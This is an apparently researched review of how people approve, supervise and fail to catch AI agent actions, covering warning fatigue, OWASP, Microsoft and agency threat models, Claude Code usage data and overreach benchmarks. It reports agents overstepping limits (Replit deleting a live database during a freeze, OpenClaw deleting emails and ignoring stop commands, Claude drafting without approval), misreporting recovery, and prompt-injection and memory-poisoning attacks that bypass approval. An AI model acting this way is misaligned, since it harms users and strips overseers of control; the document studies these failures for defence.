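Automation bias also makes people more likely to heed a browser's malware warning, which recommends leaving the site, but more likely to approve an agent's request to send an email, because the agent has already chosen that action. This is a reason to expect higher approval rates for agent prompts than the browser figures suggest, even among users who read every word.

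Errors of omission become more likely when a product adds automatic review. If a classifier normally flags risky actions, the manager may take an unflagged prompt as evidence that the action is safe. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe complacency, a related failure in which people monitor automation too loosely when other tasks compete for their attention. Users of agents normally work under these conditions, since they delegate largely so that they can do something else in the meantime.

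### The low-prevalence effect

People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for cancers in mammograms, weapons in luggage and hazards on the road.

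The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the target is, whereas habituation depends on how often the person has seen the same display. People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rare ones to wandering attention.

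The effect seems to extend to security decisions. In an experiment with 300 simulated email exchanges, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. This task is much closer to responding to an agent's prompts than looking for a shape on a screen is, because participants had to judge what they were reading.

If the effect holds for agents, users will miss a larger share of dangerous actions as those actions become rarer among the prompts. Safeguards that run before the prompt can therefore make users better or worse at catching dangerous actions. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. If the harness stops asking about 900 of the harmless actions, the base rate rises to 10%, which should make the user more alert. If it instead blocks nine of the dangerous actions and still asks about the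 rest, the base rate falls to about 0.1%. The system is safer overall, but the user is more likely to miss the one remaining dangerous action.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that have failed in the laboratory: a forced delay before responding, a video camera trained on the participant, and live feedback about which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results. A countdown on the "allow" button is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, though it might stop accidental clicks.

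Becker and colleagues had more success with test targets. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. They then added 50 displays that contained known targets, and after each one the computer showed the student where the T was. Students found more of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms. An earlier version of the method had increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, so this benefit may depend on the task.

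Airports do something similar when they project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor their screeners. The maker of an agent could insert fake dangerous prompts and tell users afterwards whether they had caught them. But in a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit depended on how often the test targets matched the real ones, so fake prompts modelled on last year's attacks might not help users catch new ones. Fake prompts would also interrupt users more often. Sasse and Rashid warn that employees can see simulated phishing emails as an attack by their own employer and trust their employer less as a result.

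### When the attacker controls the prompts

In 2022 an attacker broke into the ride-hailing company Uber by exploiting the habit of approving login requests. Many companies protect accounts with a second check after the password, often a phone notification that the employee taps to approve the login. Employees who log in several times a day get used to tapping it.

According to Uber's account of the breach, the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one, which gave the attacker access to Uber's internal systems. The attacker reportedly also messaged the contractor, posing as a member of Uber's IT staff.

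It is hard to say how much of this was due to habit rather than irritation or deception. The attacker could keep asking and needed only one approval, so a safeguard that stops most single requests can still fail against repeated ones. For example, if a person has a 5% chance of approving each request and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 requests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real decisions aren't independent, because repeated requests may make a person suspicious or lead them to give in.

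With number matching, the login screen displays a short number that the employee must type into the phone app to approve the request. An employee who hasn't tried to log in has no number to enter, so they can no longer let an attacker in by pressing a button out of habit or to stop the notifications. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for notifications from its Authenticator app in 2023. An attacker can still get round it by phoning the employee and reading out the number, or with a fake login page that passes it on, but this requires deceiving the employee, not just sending repeated requests.

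Number matching works because the attacker and the employee are looking at different login screens. With an agent, though, the manager started the session herself, and a poisoned invoice produces a prompt in the same window as her own work. Copying a number from that window would prove that she was present, but not that she had checked the recipient. Making her pick the recipient from her contacts would be a better check, because the attacker's address wouldn't match her choice.

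Harnesses could also limit repeated requests, as login systems can, and treat a burst of them as a possible attack. But a poisoned invoice might trigger harmless requests that differ from one another and from the final dangerous one, so they would be harder to recognise than repeated login attempts on the same account.

### Which findings apply to agents?

Firefox's malware warning worked under favourable conditions. It appeared rarely, was nearly always right and recommended a clear course of action. Most permission prompts have none of these advantages, so a designer shouldn't expect users to refuse dangerous actions as reliably as Firefox users avoided dangerous sites. Android's permission screen is a better guide to how much attention users will give a routine prompt.

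Agent prompts vary more than either. One may be about reading a file, the next about changing a database and the next about sending an email. The field experiment on app permissions suggests that changing the text in the same box does little to restore attention. The variety also makes the user's job harder. Students in that experiment had to remember four forbidden permissions, but nobody can give the manager a complete list of dangerous actions, because the same email may be safe to send to one person and disastrous to send to another.

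The user's decision can also require technical judgement. Android users struggled with short labels in ordinary English, and a shell command is usually harder to understand. Putting the explanation behind a link is unlikely to help. Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and no one in their Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

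Browser warnings, like agent prompts, interrupted something the user wanted to do, but users often lost little by refusing. The students' refusal rate fell even though they could pick another of the ten apps on offer that day. By contrast, if the manager refuses an action, the agent may be unable to finish a job she needs done.

The user of an agent has the advantage of knowing what she asked for, so an action unrelated to her request might surprise her into reading it. Chrome users clicked through 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates and 81.8% of those about untrusted issuers, and they spent longer on the expired-certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate is surprising because the site used to work normally. A careful attacker would therefore make the harmful action look like part of the task, such as a reply to the supplier who sent the invoice.

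Technical skill may not make users more cautious. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People testing Chrome's least stable version clicked through 54.8% of its malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt didn't measure skill directly. But these results are a reason not to assume that software developers will read a coding agent's commands, even though they are best able to understand them.

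## Do published threat models for AI agents include the user?

Published threat models for agents usually mention the user, but mainly as a safeguard who approves risky actions or as a target whom an attacker can tire out or deceive. Few deal with a well-meaning user who makes a mistake when nobody is attacking. That is a serious omission, because habituation and automation bias can occur without an attacker.

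### The user as a target

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, identifies 17 threats to agents in *Agentic AI* (2025). Two of them centre on the "human in the loop", the person who reviews or approves an agent's actions. In "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", attackers wear reviewers down with too many requests, false time pressure or needlessly complex decisions until the reviewers approve requests without much thought. In "Human Manipulation", attackers take control of an agent and exploit its user's trust. In OWASP's example, hidden instructions cause an office assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user makes the payment herself because she believes the assistant.

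A permission prompt would not help against that fraud, because the agent only gives a false answer and takes no risky action that would trigger a prompt.

OWASP describes fatigue as something attackers cause, mostly in systems where many agents together produce more requests than people can handle. Its worked example closest to the office manager's agent is an assistant connected to a user's email, files and calendar. OWASP lists 11 threats to this assistant, including human manipulation. It leaves out overwhelming the human, which it applies instead to home security cameras and to a process for paying expense claims, where an attacker floods the reviewers. Yet the experiments on repeated warnings suggest that one person with one agent can stop reading prompts even without a flood of requests.

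The cause matters when a team chooses a defence. Software might detect a sudden burst of requests, but the manager's forty a morning would look normal. Some of OWASP's remedies, such as automating low-risk approvals and limiting notifications, would help in both cases. OWASP also suggests sharing the work among several reviewers, but that doesn't help someone supervising her own agent.

OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts and practitioners to develop the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the most critical risks. Its ninth entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". OWASP's (2025) announcement describes cases in which "confident, polished explanations" misled people into approving harmful actions. SC Media reported that the entry also covers authority bias, in which people defer to an agent because it seems to be an expert.

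*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, describes an attacker who plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The entry influences the assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant then tells a finance worker that it has verified the policy requirements and the payment is safe, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. Fatigue plays no part here, since the worker may have read every word of the assistant's false assurance.

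This complicates one of OWASP's own remedies. To reduce fatigue, its threat list recommends giving reviewers short AI-written explanations so that they can decide faster, but under ASI09 the attacker uses such explanations. They are probably useful only if the attacker can't influence them, which is why Microsoft wants prompts to summarise the actual tool call rather than the agent's description of it.

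OWASP describes the Top 10 as risks that early adopters have already experienced. But in its announcement it names real incidents for memory poisoning and rogue agents and none for trust exploitation (ASI09), so it is hard to tell how often people have approved something harmful because they trusted an agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* also lists trust exploitation as a threat, but groups it with attacks on the agent's reasoning.

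### What Microsoft's red team found

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. It drew on the work of Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, as well as reviews by other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures that only agents have from older ones, such as bypassing human approval, that agents make more likely or more damaging.

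A year later it had become the main finding. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, draws on 12 months of attacks on agents already in use. Bypass of human approval was the failure that the red team exploited most consistently, "at very high frequency". The red team used three kinds of weakness:

- **Consent fatigue.** People had approved so many requests that they stopped checking them.
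- **Unreliable prompting.** The system didn't always ask for approval when it should have.
- **Gradual escalation.** No single step clearly needed review, but the combined result did.

In several tests, the attack caused serious harm, such as stolen data, without requiring the user to do anything after starting the agent.

Of the three weaknesses, only consent fatigue is clearly a lapse of attention. If no prompt appears, the user has nothing to read, and if the harm is spread over many steps, she can read each prompt carefully and still approve them all. Training users to concentrate would therefore do little about those two weaknesses. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the bypasses fell under each heading, so a team can't tell from this finding how much of the problem better attention would solve.

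The finding also describes what skilled attackers achieved when trying to get past the approval step. It doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed or how often users approve harmful actions in ordinary work. Still, it is a strong reason not to mark a threat as handled just because somebody has to click "allow". Microsoft now advises companies to audit the approval screen as they would any other security control.

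The revision adds seven failure modes, including compromised plug-ins, instructions hidden in images, and agents that reveal how their own safeguards work. All seven concern attackers or information that would help them, and none covers a user who makes a mistake that no attacker prompted.

### The user as a safeguard

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance for organisations, issued in May 2026 by six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of its main safeguards is that a person should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it, with checkpoints for steps such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

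As well as approval, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August 2026 when it commented on an incident of unintended agent behaviour, and it again recommended keeping a human in the loop.

But the joint guidance doesn't discuss approval fatigue. The agencies tell organisations to test how well an agent can get around its safeguards, including human review, but don't suggest testing the reviewers. They recommend introducing agents gradually, so that users have time to learn the agents' limitations. This is sensible, but after months of harmless approval prompts, users could also stop reading them.

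They also say that good oversight mechanisms increase users' trust in an agent. The added trust may be justified if the mechanisms work. If people click through them without checking, they trust the agent more even though it is no safer, and an attacker can exploit that trust in the way ASI09 describes.

OWASP treats people as a safeguard as well as a source of risk. In its threat list, it calls for explicit user approval when an agent uses tools for financial, medical or administrative functions, and for human checks on AI-generated code that runs with elevated privileges. Sotiropoulos recommends "per-action approval" in a presentation that also explains how users come to over-trust agents. Relying on approvals is compatible with these concerns about users if the approvals are rare and informative. But per-action approval, taken literally, means a prompt for every action, which would contribute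 to the fatigue that OWASP warns about elsewhere.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Microsoft pays most attention to ordinary mistakes in its threat-modelling guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. It tells teams to model "accidental misuse" as well as attacks and describes three patterns. Users may overestimate what the system can do. They may use its output for unintended purposes or assume that the system has safeguards it lacks. They may also accept wrong answers, typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. Microsoft wants teams to take these risks as seriously as technical failures. It also puts much of the responsibility for users' mistakes on the design, as usable security researchers have long done.

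All three patterns concern what users believe about AI. They don't cover a user who words a task loosely, connects an account the agent doesn't need, or mistypes an address. Microsoft's solutions include human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Microsoft explains that it designed its controls on the assumption that "the model may misunderstand intent", but doesn't mention that the person approving an action may also misunderstand the model.

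Microsoft's guidance also suggests that rare but severe failures may rely on manual escalation and human review, while frequent failures need automated controls. This makes sense for a specialist who investigates after an alarm has singled out a case. But because people tend to miss rare dangers, it makes much less sense for a user who has to find one bad request among hundreds of good ones.

The six agencies briefly mention several user errors. They identify agents misinterpreting ambiguous or poorly defined tasks as a common risk, but treat this as a problem with the agent's behaviour. They also note that organisations often grant permissions too broadly. In their example, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to "reduce friction" and never reviews it, but the harm comes only when an attacker exploits that access. Among the risks of third-party components, they list "users or systems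 submitting requests to the incorrect place". That one line is the closest any of the documents comes to the case of the manager who mistypes her accountant's address.

Their main safeguard, a checkpoint on outgoing data, might not protect her either. It would show her the address she had just typed, which she already believes is correct.

The agencies recommend analysing agents with STPA-Sec, which could fill the gap because it can treat a tired or mistaken user as one cause of harm among others. However, they also point organisations to OWASP's lists as a source of threats, and those lists focus on attackers, with little about accidents.

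The Replit database deletion involved no attacker, but OWASP's threat list describes it under supply chain attacks, a category it defines by adversaries tampering with components. OWASP's Top 10 announcement uses the same incident as an example of a rogue agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* treats it as a case of ever-expanding permissions, which leads readers to ask who granted the access and whether anyone reviewed it. They are less likely to ask this under either of OWASP's headings.

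Once a team counts a person as a control, its threat model should include the ways that person can fail, whether or not an attacker is involved. This applies to OWASP's threat list because its mitigations depend on human approval. There is a reasonable case for leaving users' mistakes out, since OWASP defines threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", a list of everything people might do wrong would never end, and STRIDE-HF and other methods already exist for human factors. But OWASP's list already goes beyond adversaries, because it includes agents that cause harm without any malicious input.

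### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output.

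The law therefore recognises that a reviewer can fail without being attacked, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, since training failed to prevent it in experiments. Article 14 also sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person may help, but results have been mixed in laboratory searches.

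Article 14 does not apply yet either. An amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that handles a small firm's invoices would probably fall outside both groups. If the manager used it to screen job applicants, the earlier date could well apply.

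### Permission systems in research

Permission systems decide what an agent may do on a particular user's behalf, so their designers have more reason than most to think about users. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 of them, mostly from research papers published between 2024 and 2026, and recorded which adversaries each one was meant to resist:

| Adversary | Systems |
|---|---|
| A benign but fallible agent, misled by prompt injection or its own errors | 10 |
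| Third-party tools | 6 |
| External data sources only | 2 |
| The agent's provider | 1 |
| No threat model stated | 6 |

Some systems appear in more than one row. The designers of ten systems planned for a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes, but the survey has no category for a well-meaning user who does. Michael and Roesner call for threat models to cover a wider range of adversaries, including malicious users and the companies that provide agents. They don't suggest adding mistaken users, although they note elsewhere that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

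Twelve of the systems reduce how much the user has to specify, arguably because users are fallible. In six of those, the user writes rules in plain language, and in five others the system predicts the rules from the context. These approaches change the kinds of mistakes users can make. A user who writes "don't share customer data" may forget to make an exception for the accountant, or may not notice that the agent has read the rule too narrowly.

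Some designs also rest on the unstated assumption that a user's choices during a task reflect her settled preferences. Two of the proposals update their rules based on what she allows or denies, and give her no way to prevent or reverse the update, so the system could treat one careless approval as what she always wants. Michael and Roesner object that one decision may not hold in every later situation. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw permissions after setting them.

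The commercial agents they tested didn't always show the prompt. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, they set the permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm by itself, but a threat model that relied on that setting would have been wrong about the software, however attentive the user was. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all.

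This resembles the unreliable prompting that Microsoft's red team exploited. A team testing whether approval works has to check that the prompt appears every time and that people read it.

### Does anyone say how often people fail?

Sorting the documents by how they treat the user shows where the coverage is thin:

| Document | User as a safeguard | User as a target | User as a source of error without an attacker |
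|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's threat list | Approves sensitive actions and checks risky code | Attackers exhaust or manipulate reviewers | No separate threat |
| OWASP's Top 10, as Sotiropoulos presents it | Approves individual actions | Attackers exploit over-trust | Over-trust appears mainly as something to exploit |
| Microsoft's 2026 taxonomy revision | Approves actions, through a screen that companies should audit | Attackers bypass approval | None of the seven additions |
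| Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance | Approves high-risk or irreversible actions | Attackers mislead users through the system's output | Overestimation, unintended use and overreliance |
| The six agencies' guidance | Approves high-impact actions | Little coverage | Ambiguous tasks, broad permissions and misdirected requests, all briefly |
| Article 14 | Oversees, overrides and stops the system | Not addressed | Automation bias |
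| Michael and Roesner's 21 systems | Three ask the user to judge actions as they happen | No category | No category |

The last column covers only part of the user's work. Between them, the documents include some material on vague tasks, excessive access and uncritical approval, but very little on users who fail to notice damage afterwards. Zhong and colleagues found that some people who lost files noticed late or not at all.

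None of the documents in the table gives a rate of human failure. Microsoft's "very high frequency" comes closest, but readers can't convert it to a probability without the number of attempts or successes. It also combines failures by people with failures by the software that was supposed to ask them. OWASP describes decision fatigue in some detail but doesn't estimate how quickly it sets in. Suitable figures exist for older technology, such as the refusal rates in the field experiment on app permissions.

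Microsoft advises teams to rank threats by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond. It argues against ranking them by impact multiplied by likelihood, because an event that happens once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with enough users. A team that follows this advice still needs a numerical estimate of how likely a reviewer is to miss something before it can choose between human review and an automatic block.

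Suppose two companies that build agents have identical written threat models, both listing "human approval" as the mitigation for theft of customer data. At one company, users refuse 90% of the dangerous requests they see, and at the other they refuse 20%. If 100 attacks reach the approval prompt at each company, 10 succeed at the first and 80 at the second.

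## How do people instruct, permit and supervise agents in everyday use?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses. A company can't calculate its users' catch rate from its logs, because the logs record which requests people approved but not which were dangerous. The logs do show how people use the controls, and Anthropic has published figures on this for Claude Code.

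### Approving almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but when the agent proposes a plan for a task, they reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

That is plausible, but the approval rate can't prove it. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would approve those. Suppose that 0.5% of prompts are dangerous. A careful user refuses all of these, as well as 2.5% of the harmless ones because she wants the work done differently. An inattentive user never notices a danger but refuses 3% of the harmless ones. Their approval rates are:

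- Careful user: 0.995 × 0.975 + 0.005 × 0 = 97.0%
- Inattentive user: 0.995 × 0.97 + 0.005 × 1 = 97.0%

The careful user catches every dangerous prompt, while the inattentive user catches none. A 97% approval rate would prove that users were missing dangers only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous.

The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that the same product's users do push back when they have something worth reading. But a plan describes an approach, and people may reject it because they prefer another one, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

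Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of manual approval, because it published these figures when announcing that automatic review would become the default. It also supported the change with more direct evidence, including an experiment with paid testers and a comparison of harm across permission modes.

### Rules that allow almost anything

The 97% leaves out every action that users have allowed in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, such as Python. The company doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either 48% or about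 24% of active users had a rule this broad.

An interpreter is a program that carries out whatever code it receives. The rule `python:*` requires only that a command begin with "python", and Python code can delete files, read passwords, send data over the internet or start other programs. For example, this command deletes a folder called "customers":

`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('customers')"`

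Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not stop an agent from deleting them if a permission rule lets it run code through an interpreter. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. Its automatic review now ignores them, but they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

People who write such a rule probably want to stop answering prompts about their own scripts. Some prompts also encourage broad rules. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displayed when asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files, without naming the file.

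Bypass mode was on at the start of 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions. Of all users, 62% had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This second figure is less informative because it groups people who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a harmless command, with people who never see a prompt.

These users can hardly have missed the risk, since the option that starts Claude Code this way is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Some may have had a good reason to use it, because an agent can do little damage in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Anthropic doesn't say how many bypass sessions ran in a sandbox, but it describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

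These figures come from one coding agent, before automatic review became the default for most of its plans in August 2026. The office manager is unlikely to write a rule about Python, but if she tells her agent to always allow sending email, that rule lets the agent email strangers as well as her accountant.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they stop the agent more often while it works. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

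If so, turning off prompts doesn't mean a user has stopped supervising. But people interrupt an agent for many reasons, such as a clumsy approach to the code, so the 9% is weak evidence of whether they would stop a harmful action. The study also compares new users with experienced ones, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Interruption is also a weaker safeguard than approval against sudden harm. An agent can send the customer list in a second, before the manager sees the message. Requiring approval can prevent a single irreversible action like this one, while interruption can only cut short a series of them. A threat model should therefore list the two separately.

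### Reports of damaged files

Usage figures don't show what happened after people clicked. Zhong and colleagues help fill that gap with a collection of 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 of them on GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed the agent's labels.

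User review was a contributing factor in 105 reports (36%). The user had approved everything automatically in 80 of these and faced an uninformative prompt in 31, so at least six reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals largely to workload, because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

The study's classification has no category for a user who sees a clear prompt and approves it carelessly, as the manager does with her forty-first prompt. Public reports may also include few such cases, because people would have to admit to them. The study is therefore better evidence about missing or uninformative review than about inattentive review.

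The reports also don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody has published the total number of sessions. Comparisons between products have the same problem. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Cursor for 37, but Claude Code may have more users or a busier page for reporting faults.

The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. This makes sense in a study of agents' misbehaviour, but it leaves out one kind of user error. If the manager told her agent to delete the wrong folder and it obeyed, her case would not count.

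### Mistakes in giving the task

A request can also lead to harm without an obvious mistake. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer much as a person does. They started with 66 ordinary benchmark tasks. A language model suggested harms that could plausibly occur during each one and slightly reworded the instruction to make one of those harms more likely, which produced 361 starting points. The system then ran the new instruction, checked what the agent did and revised the wording, up to ten times. It rejected any version that no longer read like a realistic, innocent request.

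The researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The search still led Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku into harmful behaviour from up to 72.5% of the starting points, and OpenAI's Operator from up to 81.6%. About a tenth of Haiku's starting points led to harm that an automatic evaluator rated high or critical. In one case, the user wanted an account with restricted access for remote logins, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine. Vague requests to clean up also led agents to delete far too much.

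Everyday users would see much lower rates because they normally give an instruction once, while this system kept searching for a wording that caused harm. Most of its successes (69% to 86%) needed at least one revision. Researchers also checked a sample of the harms the evaluator had flagged and confirmed 79.5% of them. When the team gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven agents that weren't used in the search, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once in three runs, depending on the agent.

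Not all of these can fairly be called user errors. Jones and colleagues point out that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint, which is infeasible and defeats the purpose of using ordinary language. A threat model should therefore assume that even careful users will give incomplete instructions.

Newer models also exceed their users' authority. In October 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, they did so in 19.2% of runs. For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions went beyond the instruction. They left those actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish without them. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

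The rate of overreach ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Completing the task did not mean an agent had stayed within its authorisation, since 19.1% of the runs that completed the task also included an unauthorised action. The true rate on these tasks may be higher, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance.

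*SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark for coding agents, found a similar figure of 19.51%. In one task, the user asked only for a database to be moved to a new format, but all four agents tested leaked the passwords to a live system. *SNARE* also uses scenarios chosen to elicit bad behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, since a cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused every proposal outside the agent's authority and never tired of questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that real people may give inconsistent instructions or be swayed by how an agent frames its request, so asking the office manager might help less.

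Evidence is mixed on whether harnesses that ask more often overreach less. Qu and colleagues found overreach rates of 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% for three products that are more permissive. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenHands did about as badly as the other two harnesses, and all the rates fell between 18.1% and 19.7%.

### Replit's production database

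In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a Replit agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period during which nothing in the system may change. SaaStr says that he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later said it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. The model generated this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin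 that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back, but he did recover it.

The agent ran commands that Lemkin had forbidden and gave him false information about recovery. Replit's design made both failures more dangerous. The app used a single database for testing and live data, so an experiment could destroy real records. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data.

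Lemkin also made mistakes. He didn't check whether the test version shared a database with the live one. SaaStr asks whether it was at fault for this and says the possibility had never occurred to the team. Lemkin also kept relying on written warnings after the agent had ignored earlier ones, and he believed what it said about recovery. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature.

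The Stack is sceptical of the whole story. It calls the app a hastily built pet project and notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't judge how clear his instructions were. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, nevertheless accepted that the deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised a refund and an investigation.

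Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. The separation is the most valuable change for a threat model because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions and the user never reads the manual. The planning mode helps only when the user remembers to choose it, and SaaStr doubts that it would enforce a freeze.

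### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta, so she knew far more about misbehaving agents than most users do. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer at her home, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026). The agent began deleting messages without her approval.

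Yue was watching the agent and asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it three times from her phone to stop. It carried on, and one of its commands included a note to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that she lost her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

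Yue's explanation was compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions dropping out of an agent's context, and 38 of the model ignoring instructions.

The agent gave a different account. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had violated it. Yue's explanation is more convincing, because a model can easily agree with an accusation, even a false one. But neither explanation justifies the agent's continuing after she told it to stop.

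Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she assumed it would work on the real one. That test couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only in long conversations. She had also given the agent permission to delete emails when the task only required reading them.

The designers played a larger part, because they let a safety rule depend on text that the harness could discard and gave her no reliable way to use her phone to stop the agent. Yan (2026) observes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in natural language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary.

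| | Replit | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's failure | Ran forbidden commands and gave false information about recovery | Deleted emails without approval and kept going when told to stop |
| Designer's failure | Put test and live data in one database and had no enforceable freeze | Let compaction remove a safety rule and provided no reliable remote stop |
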